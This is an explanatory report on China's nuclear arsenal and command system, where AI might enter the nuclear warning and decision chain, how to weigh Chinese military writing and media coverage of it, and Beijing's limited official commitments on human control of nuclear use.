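# Chinese Views of AI in Military and Nuclear Affairs, and Divisions Within China's Leadership

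## How do China's nuclear forces work, and where could AI enter them?

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and now has about 620 warheads, the third-largest arsenal after those of Russia and the United States. Its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are also adopting artificial intelligence (AI), and Chinese leaders, officers, diplomats and researchers disagree about how AI will affect the country's nuclear forces. Some fear that it will help an enemy find China's missiles or mislead the people who command them. Others expect better warning and fewer mistakes. Much of the disagreement arises because the nuclear force is fairly small, the government has promised never to strike first, and a handful of people in Beijing control the weapons.

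### No first use and the second strike

Since 1964 China has declared that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons, a policy known as no first use. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, notes that the government repeated this policy in two policy papers in 2025, along with an unconditional promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. The government also says that it keeps its forces at the "minimum level required for national security", but it doesn't put a number on that minimum.

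If a country rules out using nuclear weapons first, its deterrent depends on second-strike capability, which is the ability to absorb a first attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Counterforce attacks threaten that ability by targeting the country's nuclear weapons and their command systems.

Suppose an attacker destroyed nine in ten of a country's warheads before they could be launched. The United States, with a stockpile of about 3,700, would have about 370 left. China would have about 62, and American missile defenses would then try to intercept those. Real attacks would not fall so evenly, and submarines at sea are far harder to find than silos. Still, a large force could withstand an improvement in the attacker's ability to locate launchers that might leave a small force with almost nothing to retaliate with.

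In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, the nuclear historian Hui Zhang (2026) attributes China's recent expansion chiefly to concern about American counterforce and missile defenses. Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could destroy a country like West Germany. By the 1980s Chinese leaders judged their force sufficient because it could strike back at Soviet cities, and they stopped building. In 2019 the arsenal still had only roughly 290 warheads, a minority of which could have hit the American mainland. By Zhang's account, Beijing came to see Washington as its main adversary after 2011 and settled the scale of the new force during Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16.

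Some US officials and analysts instead see a bid for parity, or preparation to coerce neighbors or fight a limited nuclear war. The hardware alone is not enough to tell which view is right, because missiles that can survive an attack are useful for all of these purposes. Zhang's reading has the advantage of explaining the timing.

### The size and shape of the arsenal

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that China's stockpile held about 600 warheads in January 2025 and 620 a year later. The breakdown below comes from *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026*, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published in July 2026.

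| Type | Launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles in the new desert silos (DF-31B) | 320 | 150 |
| Other intercontinental missiles, in older silos or on trucks | 155 | 259 |
| Intermediate-range missiles (DF-26) | 300 | 100 |
| Submarine-launched missiles, on six submarines | 72 | 72 |
| Bombers | 20 | 20 |
| Warheads for systems not yet in service | – | 19 |
| Total | 867 | 620 |

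China has built the 320 silos in three fields since 2020 and, according to the estimates behind the table, has produced about half the warheads meant for them. The DF-26 can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and the table's figures rest on an assumption that roughly a third of its launchers have a nuclear mission. The six submarines can carry a total of 72 missiles, with one warhead each. Zhang counts the submarine force among the parts of the buildup that face real limits.

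SIPRI and the Bulletin agree on the total largely because the same researchers produce both estimates. The summary of their Bulletin article, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), rounds the figure to "approximately 600". The main separate estimate is the US Defense Department's. Its December 2025 report, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025), put the stockpile in the "low 600s through 2024" and said that production had slowed but China was still likely to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

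Critics think these counts are too low. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) cites General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who said in 2025 that China had outpaced every previous American estimate. That record is a good reason to put wide margins around the forecast for 2030, but it is not enough to produce a better count for today.

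The estimates differ more on how many silos are loaded. In December 2025, the Pentagon reported missiles in more than 100 of them, while SIPRI (2026) wrote in a June press release that China had loaded "hundreds" by January. A loaded silo may hold a missile without a nuclear warhead, because China keeps most of its warheads in storage, away from the launchers. Kristensen and Korda estimate that perhaps 34 warheads were with operational forces in January 2026, "with considerable uncertainty". The comparable American figure was 1,770.

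### Who gives the order

The Central Military Commission (CMC), the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces, has authority over China's nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping chairs it, and removals have reduced its membership in recent years. Under the CMC, the Rocket Force, a service of the PLA, operates most of the nuclear missiles. The navy operates the submarines, and the air force operates the bombers.

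Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that leaders use to learn of an attack, decide on a response and send orders to nuclear forces. The Chinese government publishes principles for NC3 but very little about how its own system works. Much of what outsiders believe about that system comes from a March 2024 reconstruction by Wood, Stone and Corbett for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research center.

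According to Saalman's summary of their findings, the Rocket Force fights conventional campaigns under the PLA's joint commanders, who direct several services at once. In a nuclear campaign, the CMC would most likely bypass those commanders and send the order directly to the launch units to save time. Command decisions would come from the Joint Operations Command Center in Beijing. The theater commands and the services have their own command posts in hardened bunkers, on road vehicles or in aircraft.

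Warning data appears to take a different route from launch orders. Radars and satellites feed the joint theater command posts, whose staff collect and analyze the information and pass it on. If the reconstruction is right about both routes, the theater commands would help determine what the CMC believes when it orders a launch, even though the order itself bypasses them. Software at a theater headquarters could therefore affect a nuclear decision in which nobody there has a say. However, the three researchers themselves use the phrase "most likely", and they worked from outside the system.

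### Is China moving to launch on warning?

China has traditionally kept its warheads in storage, which gives leaders time to think. They would wait out an attack, confirm that it had happened, and retaliate later with whatever survived. Launch on warning means retaliating after sensors report an incoming attack but before the warheads explode. This allows missiles in silos, which anyone with satellite images can locate, to be launched before they are destroyed. However, leaders must act on sensor data alone.

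Since 2022 the Pentagon has assessed that China is adopting something very close to this, which it calls "early warning counterstrike". Kristensen and Korda set out the evidence. China has at least three early-warning satellites, which the Pentagon says can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command center within three to four minutes. Large ground radars could probably then confirm the track. Russia and the United States likewise rely on two independent kinds of sensor before they would authorize a launch. Rocket Force units also rehearse firing before enemy missiles can reach them. Liang (2026) reports in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* that China test-fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024.

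An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, so an alert four minutes after launch would leave about 25 minutes before impact. A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast would leave much less time.

The Chinese government has not confirmed any of this. Its November 2025 paper on arms control mentioned improving "strategic early warning" and "rapid response", but as Liang observes, that does not amount to announcing a launch-on-warning policy. Storing warheads separately from missiles is also evidence against such a policy, because a missile without its warhead cannot be used to retaliate within minutes. Kristensen and Korda know of no public evidence that the missiles in the new silos carry nuclear warheads, though they think a few might during exercises. There is good evidence that China is acquiring the means to launch on warning, but much weaker evidence about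 whether its leaders have decided to rely on them. They could hold the option in reserve for a crisis.

On paper, launching on warning would not break China's promise of no first use, since the enemy would have fired first. But if Chinese leaders launched on a false warning, China would be the first to use nuclear weapons, whatever they had intended.

### AI along the nuclear chain

Chinese military planners describe modernization in three stages. Mechanization gave the PLA modern vehicles, ships and aircraft. Informatization connected them through sensors, computers and data networks. Intelligentization uses AI to do some of the work of interpreting data, making plans and controlling machines. The stages overlap, and AI depends heavily on the networks built during informatization. Intelligentization covers the whole military and did not start as a nuclear program. Saalman points out that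 China's 2017 national AI plan refers to nuclear matters only once, in a brief mention of security at civil nuclear power stations.

A nuclear response has six steps: detection, assessment, options, decision, transmission and delivery. AI could enter at each step, with very different consequences. In 2019, the analyst Elsa Kania already saw possible PLA uses in early warning, decision support, targeting and secure communications. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) gives one of the fullest accounts of the dangers. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, works from American doctrine, so the account illustrates the kinds of task involved but is not evidence of Chinese practice.

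At the detection step, satellites register the heat of a rocket and radars track the object in flight. Software has to distinguish a missile from a forest fire, a glint of sunlight or a civilian space launch. Machine learning is good at this kind of sorting when it has many examples, but nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train it on tests and simulations. Any warning system can report an attack that is not happening or miss a real one. Setting it to react to fainter signals reduces missed attacks but produces more false alarms. Better software can reduce both errors, but someone must still decide how strong a signal has to be to trigger a warning.

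Assessment means working out from the signals how many missiles are coming, from where, toward what, and with which kind of warhead. AI could combine radar tracks with intelligence reports and intercepted messages far faster than human staff could. Saalman expects AI to help the Rocket Force most at this stage, by sifting large amounts of data and passing on the results in time. Shanahan worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, which grows under stress and time pressure. An enemy could also feed the system forged recordings of political leaders. If an intelligence office far from the nuclear forces uses a language model to draft its reports, senior leaders may never learn that AI shaped what they read.

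Next, planners turn the assessment into options. They need to know which launchers have survived, which targets those launchers can reach and how many warheads would get past the defenses. A program could calculate and rank thousands of combinations while the missiles were still in the air. This is called decision support: software sorts information or proposes options, but a person formally makes the decision. The software can still influence that decision, partly through the options it omits. For example, a leader who receives three plans for immediate retaliation may not consider waiting.

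Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 to keep the launch decision in human hands. A system could follow that rule and still use AI at every other step. The chairman of the CMC might learn that forty missiles are heading for the silo fields, that the computer rates the warning as 97 percent certain, that impact is eleven minutes away, and that the second of three plans preserves the most warheads. The chairman could refuse, but software would have produced the count, the confidence figure, the deadline and the ranking, and there would be no time to check any of them. A human would legally have made the decision, but a flaw in the software could still have determined it. A promise about the launch decision therefore leaves open most of the questions about AI in nuclear command.

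The order must then reach the launch units with proof that it is genuine, over networks that the attacker will have tried to jam or destroy. AI could find working routes through a damaged network and detect intruders in it. The direct line that Wood, Stone and Corbett describe would make transmission fast, but would leave fewer people along the way who might question a strange order.

In the last step, delivery, AI could help mobile launchers choose routes and hiding places, and help missiles steer around defenses. It could also predict, long before any crisis, which parts of a missile will fail. Mistakes in delivery affect whether a weapon arrives and what it hits. They have little effect on whether leaders choose to fire, though leaders who trust their missiles to survive and get through have less reason to hurry.

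It is uncertain how much of this already happens anywhere. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that AI helps develop and operate many NC3 systems around the world. They assume that it is mostly used for supporting work such as maintenance, training and routine monitoring, and not for targeting, crisis advice or launch authority. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into NC3. These accounts may differ partly because they define NC3 differently. Shanahan also thought it almost certain that AI would enter the conventional sensors, intelligence tools and networks around NC3. In China, those conventional systems are hard to separate from NC3 because the Rocket Force handles both conventional and nuclear missiles.

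## What can outsiders learn from Chinese military writing, and what stays hidden?

Foreign researchers cannot inspect China's nuclear command system or question the people who run it. To learn how Chinese officers and experts think about AI, they mostly read what those people publish. This large body of writing ranges from Xi Jinping's speeches to engineers' papers on recognizing radar signals. How much a text reveals about policy depends on who wrote it, for whom, and whether the author helped make decisions.

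### Which sources carry the most authority?

The PLA does not publish its most authoritative documents. Its formal strategy, the "military strategic guidelines", is secret. In November 2020 the CMC issued trial guidelines for joint operations, partly because intelligent and unmanned weapons were spreading. Lyle Morris of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who previously worked at RAND and the US Defense Department, notes in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* (2026) that the PLA has yet to release the full text.

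Among public sources, leaders' speeches and government white papers carry the most authority, because officials and officers must follow them. *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (Stokes, 2024) quotes Xi's call in 2022 to "speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". Officers and foreign readers can tell from that line that Xi supports AI projects, but not whether he wants AI in missile warning. White papers are similarly general, and the government rarely issues one on defense as a whole. The latest dates from 2019, before today's language models existed.

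The best-known PLA textbook is the *Science of Military Strategy*. The PLA's two leading institutes, the Academy of Military Science and the National Defense University, have produced six editions of it over four decades. In *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University calls the series "doctrinal teaching materials". China's National Defense University has used earlier editions to train commanders at the rank of senior colonel and above. The books are not themselves doctrine, but Wuthnow thinks they probably draw on secret documents, including the strategic guidelines. They show what the heads of military education want senior officers to learn.

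Analysts disagree about the significance of the 2020 edition. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, calls it "a decisive doctrinal turn" that makes AI-driven war the PLA's main model of future conflict. Wuthnow saw broad similarities with the 2017 revision, and Morris thinks the 2020 text mostly recycles older ideas. The new emphasis is good evidence that senior officers now study AI, but the book is not doctrine, so calling it a doctrinal turn goes too far. Morris relies more on the 2013 edition because of its detail and its authors' standing, though it is now 13 years old. PLA participants in an unofficial dialogue suggested to Morris that neither institute has a new edition coming.

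The textbooks on nuclear operations are older still. *Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, about the missile force, appeared in 2004, when the Rocket Force was a lesser branch called the Second Artillery Corps. *Science of Campaigns*, the main text on how the PLA would fight large operations, dates from 2006. Both were written before the Party adopted intelligentization, so they describe how the PLA expected to fight two decades ago and are no help in understanding its views on AI.

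Foreign readers sometimes ignore these differences of rank. War on the Rocks' *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?*, a beginner's guide, treats it as a warning sign when an analyst prefers *Unrestricted Warfare* to the *Science of Military Strategy*. Two PLA colonels wrote *Unrestricted Warfare* in 1999, and it became far more famous abroad than any Chinese military textbook.

The *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' main newspaper, prints news, official announcements and opinion pieces by serving officers. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organization RAND, tracks the newspaper from January 2024 to July 2025. Each month, the newspaper ran one or two articles on how AI could strengthen the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it. The writers' institutions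 included combat brigades, military universities and the Academy of Military Science. When the newspaper publishes such an article, its editors evidently consider the idea fit for the whole force to read, but the Central Military Commission may or may not have adopted it.

Military academy journals give authors more room to argue. Morris considers *China Military Science* and *Military Art* the most authoritative of them. The Academy of Military Science publishes both and is also responsible for developing PLA doctrine, according to *People's Liberation Army* (2023), a brief by the US Army's Foreign Military Studies Office. However, McReynolds cautions in *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare* that one PLA author's views on strategy may not match the institution's position. The journals are most useful for showing which arguments officers are allowed to make in public.

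Civilian think tanks differ widely in how close they are to power. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations is formally a research institute, but *Lost in Translation* (Garcia, 2026) describes it as an arm of the Ministry of State Security whose main customer is the Party commission that sets foreign policy. Its reports may reveal more about leaders' thinking on foreign policy than an article by a military lecturer. University professors with no such customer may speak only for themselves, so the label "civilian" is a poor guide to an author's influence.

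Technical papers have the least authority, but the people who write them work most closely with the technology. A team at an air force university that publishes a method for classifying enemy radars has the skill to try it and probably the funding, but nobody can tell from the paper whether a unit ever received the system. Procurement documents have a similar weakness. Reuters reviewed patents, tenders and papers and described a November 2024 PLA tender for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout together, but could not establish whether anyone had fulfilled it (Taipei Times, 2025).

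### Five reviews of the literature

With so much in print, a reader can find a Chinese article to support almost any view. Several researchers have therefore read large numbers of articles and reported the overall pattern.

*Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defense engineers and academics at leading universities. These Chinese writers expected AI to improve detection, targeting and strikes. They also expected it to undermine strategic stability, which means roughly that neither side has good reason to strike first. The reasons they gave most often were that AI could cause miscalculation or escalation and reduce a country's ability to retaliate. CSET found that they tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes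 by citing outdated or inaccurate projections. It compared this to the Cold War "missile gap", a Soviet lead that many Americans feared but that did not exist.

*Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews over 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future warfare. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at CSET, told Lawfare that he began the work because people in government and business kept telling him that China cared less about AI risks than Americans did, and their reasons never satisfied him. He spent about six months reading the journals. Most of the writers worked for the PLA or the defense industry, and the vast majority feared that faster operations and handing decisions to machines could make conflicts spiral out of control. Almost every article that dealt with escalation argued that AI would make it harder to contain. Bresnick does not say when the articles were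 published, and he states that they are not authoritative PLA guidance.

Jinghan Zeng's *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025) covers the longest period. Zeng searched CNKI, China's largest academic database, for every article with both "intelligent" and "military" in its title, and found 140 from 1988 to 2022, totaling more than 800,000 Chinese characters. The first, from 1988, was about software for military decision support, and its author urged China to hurry because the Americans were moving quickly. Interest then stayed low until 2015–16, when it rose after the Pentagon announced a plan to stay ahead through new technology and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a champion at the board game Go. The most cited of the 140 articles is about AlphaGo's military potential.

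Ninety of the 140 articles mention the United States, and they name it more often than all other countries combined. Zeng reads this as a mixture of anxiety and admiration, and sees more concern with catching up than with overtaking. Calls for caution are rare, though in 2022 Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned that adopting AI hastily could bring the PLA "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Zeng notes that people who choose to write about military AI tend to believe in it. The search also required the word "military" in the title, so an article called "Artificial intelligence and nuclear stability" would have been left out.

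The RAND study is the most recent of the academic reviews. Wang and colleagues read more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025, which they found in 16 journals and through keyword searches of Chinese media. Most of the research was about finding, tracking and hitting targets faster, coordinating drones, and moving data between them. Logistics was a distant second. The writers they reviewed described problems such as scarce data, commanders who understand AI poorly, hacking, and software that invents facts. They wrote little about escalation or about AI acting outside human control.

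In November 2026 the *New York Times* published a review by Chris Buckley, its chief China correspondent, based on more than 100 recent Chinese studies and interviews with experts and former American officials. Buckley found military researchers worried that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles, according to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). Buckley's review is the only one of the five to focus on nuclear forces.

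| Review | Sample | Years covered | How the reviewer chose or read it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 58 journal articles | 2016–2020 | Sorted arguments with one framework | AI will improve strikes and undermine stability |
| Bresnick | Over 50 academic articles | Not stated | Read articles on AI and future warfare | Nearly all that discuss escalation expect AI to worsen it |
| Zeng | 140 academic articles | 1988–2022 | Searched titles for two keywords | 90 mention the United States; few urge caution |
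| Wang and colleagues | Over 100 journal and news pieces | January 2024–July 2025 | Used 16 journals and searched news media | Most concern faster strikes; few discuss escalation |
| *New York Times*, as told by Stanciuc | Over 100 studies | Recent | Combined reading with interviews | Researchers fear that American AI could expose missiles |

The reviews by CSET, Zeng and the RAND team all found Chinese authors who expect AI to change warfare greatly and who think the PLA is struggling with it, citing a lack of data, a lack of trained people or slow progress. They usually treat the United States as both the point of comparison and the threat.

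Bresnick and the RAND team seem to disagree about escalation. Bresnick found that worry about it was nearly universal, while the RAND team found hardly any. Wang and colleagues suggest that PLA researchers may not appreciate the risk, may discuss it only in secret or internal journals, or may leave it to civilians who specialize in safety. Much of the difference probably comes from what each reviewer read. The 16 journals in the RAND sample include *Control Theory and Applications* and *Tactical Missile Technology*, and an engineer writing there about guidance systems has no reason to discuss a crisis over Taiwan. The choice of journals cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the RAND team also searched the *PLA Daily* and state television.

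The two findings can both be right. Suppose Chinese authors published 1,000 articles on military AI, of which 50 discussed escalation, 48 of them with alarm. A researcher who looked up those 50 would report near-unanimous concern, while one who sampled 100 of the 1,000 at random would expect only about five to discuss escalation at all. On this reading, most Chinese experts who study escalation fear AI's effect on it, but they make up a small part of the PLA's AI community.

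The samples total some 450 articles, but that figure overstates the evidence. CSET's whole period falls within Zeng's, so some articles may appear in both samples. Bresnick's sample may also overlap with the 59 articles that CSET used for a later study of obstacles to Chinese military AI. Each review also counts a cadet's essay the same as a senior strategist's. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no good way to judge which articles mattered most, since the newest had not had time to gather citations.

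### What the published record leaves out

The people who write these articles do not decide nuclear policy, though some hold high rank. Major General Zeng Haiqing, whom the RAND team quotes on "instant kills" by intelligent weapons, served in the Henan Provincial Military District, not in nuclear command. Xi and whoever remains on the CMC have final authority over nuclear weapons, and they publish almost nothing on how AI should be used with those weapons.

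Even well-placed Chinese authors may know little about their own country's nuclear system. Many top officials and experts are uninformed about the government's nuclear strategy, according to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, which summarizes nuclear policy scholar Tong Zhao's essay *The Bomb Is Back* (2026). A Chinese academic can read American congressional testimony, Pentagon reports and decades of memoirs about how the United States would order a launch, but nothing comparable exists for China. An expert in Beijing may therefore be able to describe American nuclear command in more detail than China's, and articles about "nuclear decision-making" may rest almost entirely on the American case.

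Satellite imagery cannot make up for this, because it can show silos but not software. Stokes notes that the uses of AI in command and support are especially hard to observe for that reason. In 2024, Stokes found little open information about specific AI systems that the PLA had put into service.

Chinese military writing is also hard to interpret because it borrows from American sources. Chinese strategists follow American military plans closely, and Zeng shows that they also adopt American terms and concepts. An American think tank might warn that AI could speed up nuclear decisions, a Chinese officer might cite the warning, and an American analyst might then cite the officer as evidence of Chinese fear. The officer may well be sincere, and the choice of this idea over others is informative, but the Chinese article adds no independent evidence that the danger is real. CSET's finding about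 outdated projections shows that errors can spread the same way.

Chinese authors also write under political control. Wang and colleagues observe that Chinese news media stress political correctness and may leave out weaknesses inconvenient to the Party. They found detailed coverage of AI in warehouses and supply, but only conceptual discussion of AI that speeds up combat decisions. In February 2025 the government issued new rules on military information online. Morris reports that the rules forbid people to produce or spread military secrets and other undisclosed information, including information on weapons tests, exercises and unit capabilities. He sees early signs of a chilling effect. The rules may help explain gaps in coverage since then, but they cannot explain every gap the RAND team found, because they were issued 13 months into the 19-month period it studied.

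Censorship affects some opinions more than others. An author who writes that American AI is dangerous and that China must move faster offends nobody and may help a laboratory win funding. CSET found that Chinese experts often use the gap with the United States to justify more research and investment. An author who thinks the gap is exaggerated, or that the leadership is wrong to hurry, has less to gain by publishing. The literature therefore probably overstates how many Chinese experts believe China must move faster, though nobody can measure by how much.

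Foreign readers are also losing access to what the Chinese do print. The PLA appears to have stopped making *China Military Science* publicly available, according to Morris, and some years ago it closed off the newspapers of the air force and the navy. Many journals do not offer full texts online, so the RAND team sometimed had to work from abstracts or summaries. The US government has also reduced access. For decades the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, a branch of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), translated Chinese media and military writing, and university libraries could subscribe, but the CIA ended the last public version in 2013. A few internal PLA texts still reach outsiders. A monograph by Wuthnow, published by the Center for the Study of Chinese Military Affairs at the US National Defense University, draws on such texts to examine how the PLA would deter American intervention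 in Asia.

Translation can change an author's meaning. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a machine with broad human-level ability, or just "general-purpose AI". *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, a page on the forum LessWrong, credits this point to the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. A translator who chooses the first meaning can make a routine article about versatile software look like a plan to build AGI.

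Other terms have a history that English readers miss. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations described relations with the United States as a "strategic stalemate". In English the phrase suggests deadlock, but Garcia explains that any Chinese policy reader would recognize the second phase of Mao's theory of protracted war, in which the weaker side uses a pause to gain strength before going on the offensive. Machine translation lets more people read Chinese texts, but Morris doubts that it can supply this kind of context or show how influential an author is.

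Finally, some statements are meant for foreigners. The institute released its report on the morning that President Donald Trump landed in Beijing, so American officials may have been among its intended readers. A Chinese scholar who answers a question from an American newspaper knows that officials in both capitals may read the reply. Such statements can be honest, but China gains if Washington believes that American AI is making nuclear war more likely, because that belief strengthens the case for American restraint. There is less reason to suspect this motive in articles that Chinese engineers write for each other.

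### From "two researchers" to "China fears"

In one week of November 2026, journalists turned a Chinese study's sentence about a possible change in American procedure into a statement about a whole country. The study, by two researchers at the Academy of Military Science, discussed AI in American nuclear decision-making and said the United States "could" shorten the process from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes "to 90 seconds or less".

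The *New York Times* published Buckley's review on November 23. Stanciuc's report on it for the technology site The Next Web the same day correctly began with "Chinese military researchers", but its headline used "China's military" instead. A line below the headline mentioned "studies" warning that American AI could cut "nuclear decision time" to 90 seconds, without making clear that this was the Americans' own decision time.

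In Benin, Noude's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) had a similar mismatch between headline and summary. The headline attributed the fear that American AI would destroy China's missiles to the Chinese army, while the summary attributed the doubts to only some of the country's military researchers. A day later, CNN Indonesia published *China Takut AI Amerika Bisa Sangat Cepat Hancurkan Nuklir Beijing* (2026), or "China fears American AI could very quickly destroy Beijing's nukes". By November 30, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan had attributed the alarm to Beijing itself in *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي* (2026), which means "Beijing sounds the alarm: Washington's 'algorithms' shake nuclear deterrence". A subheading called the 90 seconds a nightmare that haunts the great powers.

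Without inventing anything, these journalists turned "researchers" into "the army", then "China", then "Beijing", and a possibility into an alarm. Scholars make a milder version of the same mistake. Wang and colleagues write that many PLA "decisionmakers" are starting to recognize the difficulties of adopting AI, though their evidence is mostly what researchers and officers have published, and they are careful about the difference in their own appendix. The habit is also older than the interest in AI. In 2019, Wuthnow discussed the bold claims Americans were making about Beijing's long-range goals in The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions*.

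The broader claim may still be true. According to Stanciuc, Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst of Chinese nuclear strategy, told the *New York Times* that in Beijing's view AI makes it much harder for the missiles to survive. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, wrote to the newspaper that Beijing takes the risks very seriously. Neither a hundred articles by researchers nor the sentence about 90 seconds could establish the claim, so the support for it here depends on Brown's and Sun's judgment.

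### Is it all cheap talk?

CSET objects that official pronouncements from Beijing may be "cheap talk", the economists' term for statements that listeners have little reason to believe because the speaker risks nothing by making them. It adds that high-level plans are a poor guide to what engineers are building. It therefore turns to writing by the officers, engineers and academics who work on military AI from day to day.

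A skeptic can doubt journal articles for the same reason as speeches. Authors know which themes the leadership favors, and they can praise intelligentization in an article or a speech without committing anyone to anything.

This is a fair reason to discount the enthusiasm, but a weaker reason to discount the rest of the literature. Few Americans will ever see a Chinese paper on radar jamming, so publishing one would be a poor way to deceive Washington. Some authors also cast doubt on official thinking. PLA theory holds that China can control military crises and even benefit from them, but the experts Bresnick read mostly argue that AI will make crises harder to control. Ambition and flattery do not easily explain that argument. Complaints about poor data and untrained commanders are also awkward for the PLA, though they may be partly requests for funds.

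These writers also have ways to reach the people in charge. The Academy of Military Science, where the two researchers who wrote the 90-second sentence work, helps write doctrine. Textbook authors train future senior commanders. When leaders ask for options on missile warning, their advisers are likely to start from ideas already circulating in these institutions. Bassler and Noon (2021) take the same middle position in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, where they regard the theorists' writings as "not authoritative" but a valuable glimpse of where PLA thinking may go.

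If an idea appears often in this literature, Chinese leaders have probably had the chance to hear it, though they may not accept it. Outsiders can infer much less from an idea's absence, since its supporters may be writing in journals that foreigners can't access.

Ignoring the literature can also lead to mistakes. Morris has played China's side in American war games and watched teammates propose early nuclear strikes on American targets, contrary to the PLA's textbooks and past conduct. Morris thinks they were imagining what Americans would do in China's place. Intelligence agencies also depend on open sources. Secret methods are good at finding hidden equipment, but Jonah Victor argues in *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024), an article in the CIA's journal, that published material usually provides the foundation for judging what leaders intend.

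Researchers do not yet know how well Chinese military articles predict the weapons China acquires. Wang and colleagues suggest that future research compare journals with exercises and equipment over several years to find out. Contracts offer a partial check. CSET has collected 2,857 award notices for AI-related defense work from 2023 and 2024. These notices can show that a project received money, but not what commanders think of the result. The PLA is also unlikely to publish notices for its most sensitive nuclear command purchases.

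## What has the Chinese government committed itself to on AI and nuclear weapons?

China has made few official statements on AI in war. The most specific promise is a single sentence from November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The other main texts deal with weapons in general or AI in general. None of these statements limits the use of AI in early warning, threat assessment or target planning. They are political statements, not treaties, and no outside body checks whether China keeps to them.

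### From "relevant weapon systems" to the launch decision

In December 2021 China submitted a paper on military AI to the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In this paper, *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs demanded above all that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control". The ministry also wanted people to be able to suspend such systems at any time and to bear final responsibility for them.

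The paper doesn't mention nuclear weapons or explain which systems are "relevant", partly because the convention deals with conventional arms. The demand for suspension also suits a drone better than a ballistic missile, which can't be recalled after launch. A nuclear missile might still count as a relevant weapon system, but the ministry didn't say whether it does.

Most of the paper is advice on what "countries need to" do, with no account of what China itself had done or would do. One recommendation is to avoid the "premature use" of technologies that may have serious consequences, which could matter a great deal for nuclear forces. Read strictly, it could be an argument against using poorly tested software in missile warning, but each country would judge for itself what is premature.

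The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in October 2023, does not mention nuclear weapons. It is mainly about civilian AI, and covers privacy, discrimination, open-source software and access for developing countries. In its only sentence on military AI, the ministry asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible. In a separate passage on testing, it tells research and development organizations to ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

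Xi and Biden met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, two months before Biden left office. They signed no joint document, but each government published its own account. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both leaders saw a need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before.

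*Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, published in the newsletter Pekingnology, prints the two governments' accounts together. China's foreign ministry used the same words about nuclear weapons as the American account, so Beijing can't later dismiss them as an American interpretation. The sentence about nuclear weapons doesn't mention AI, but both governments put it in their paragraph on AI. Only the American account adds that the leaders stressed developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese omission probably means little, because China had used almost the same phrase in 2021 and 2023.

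The United States had already promised more on its own. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons (quoted in Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI study). "Informing" a decision would include at least some warning and assessment, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision itself.

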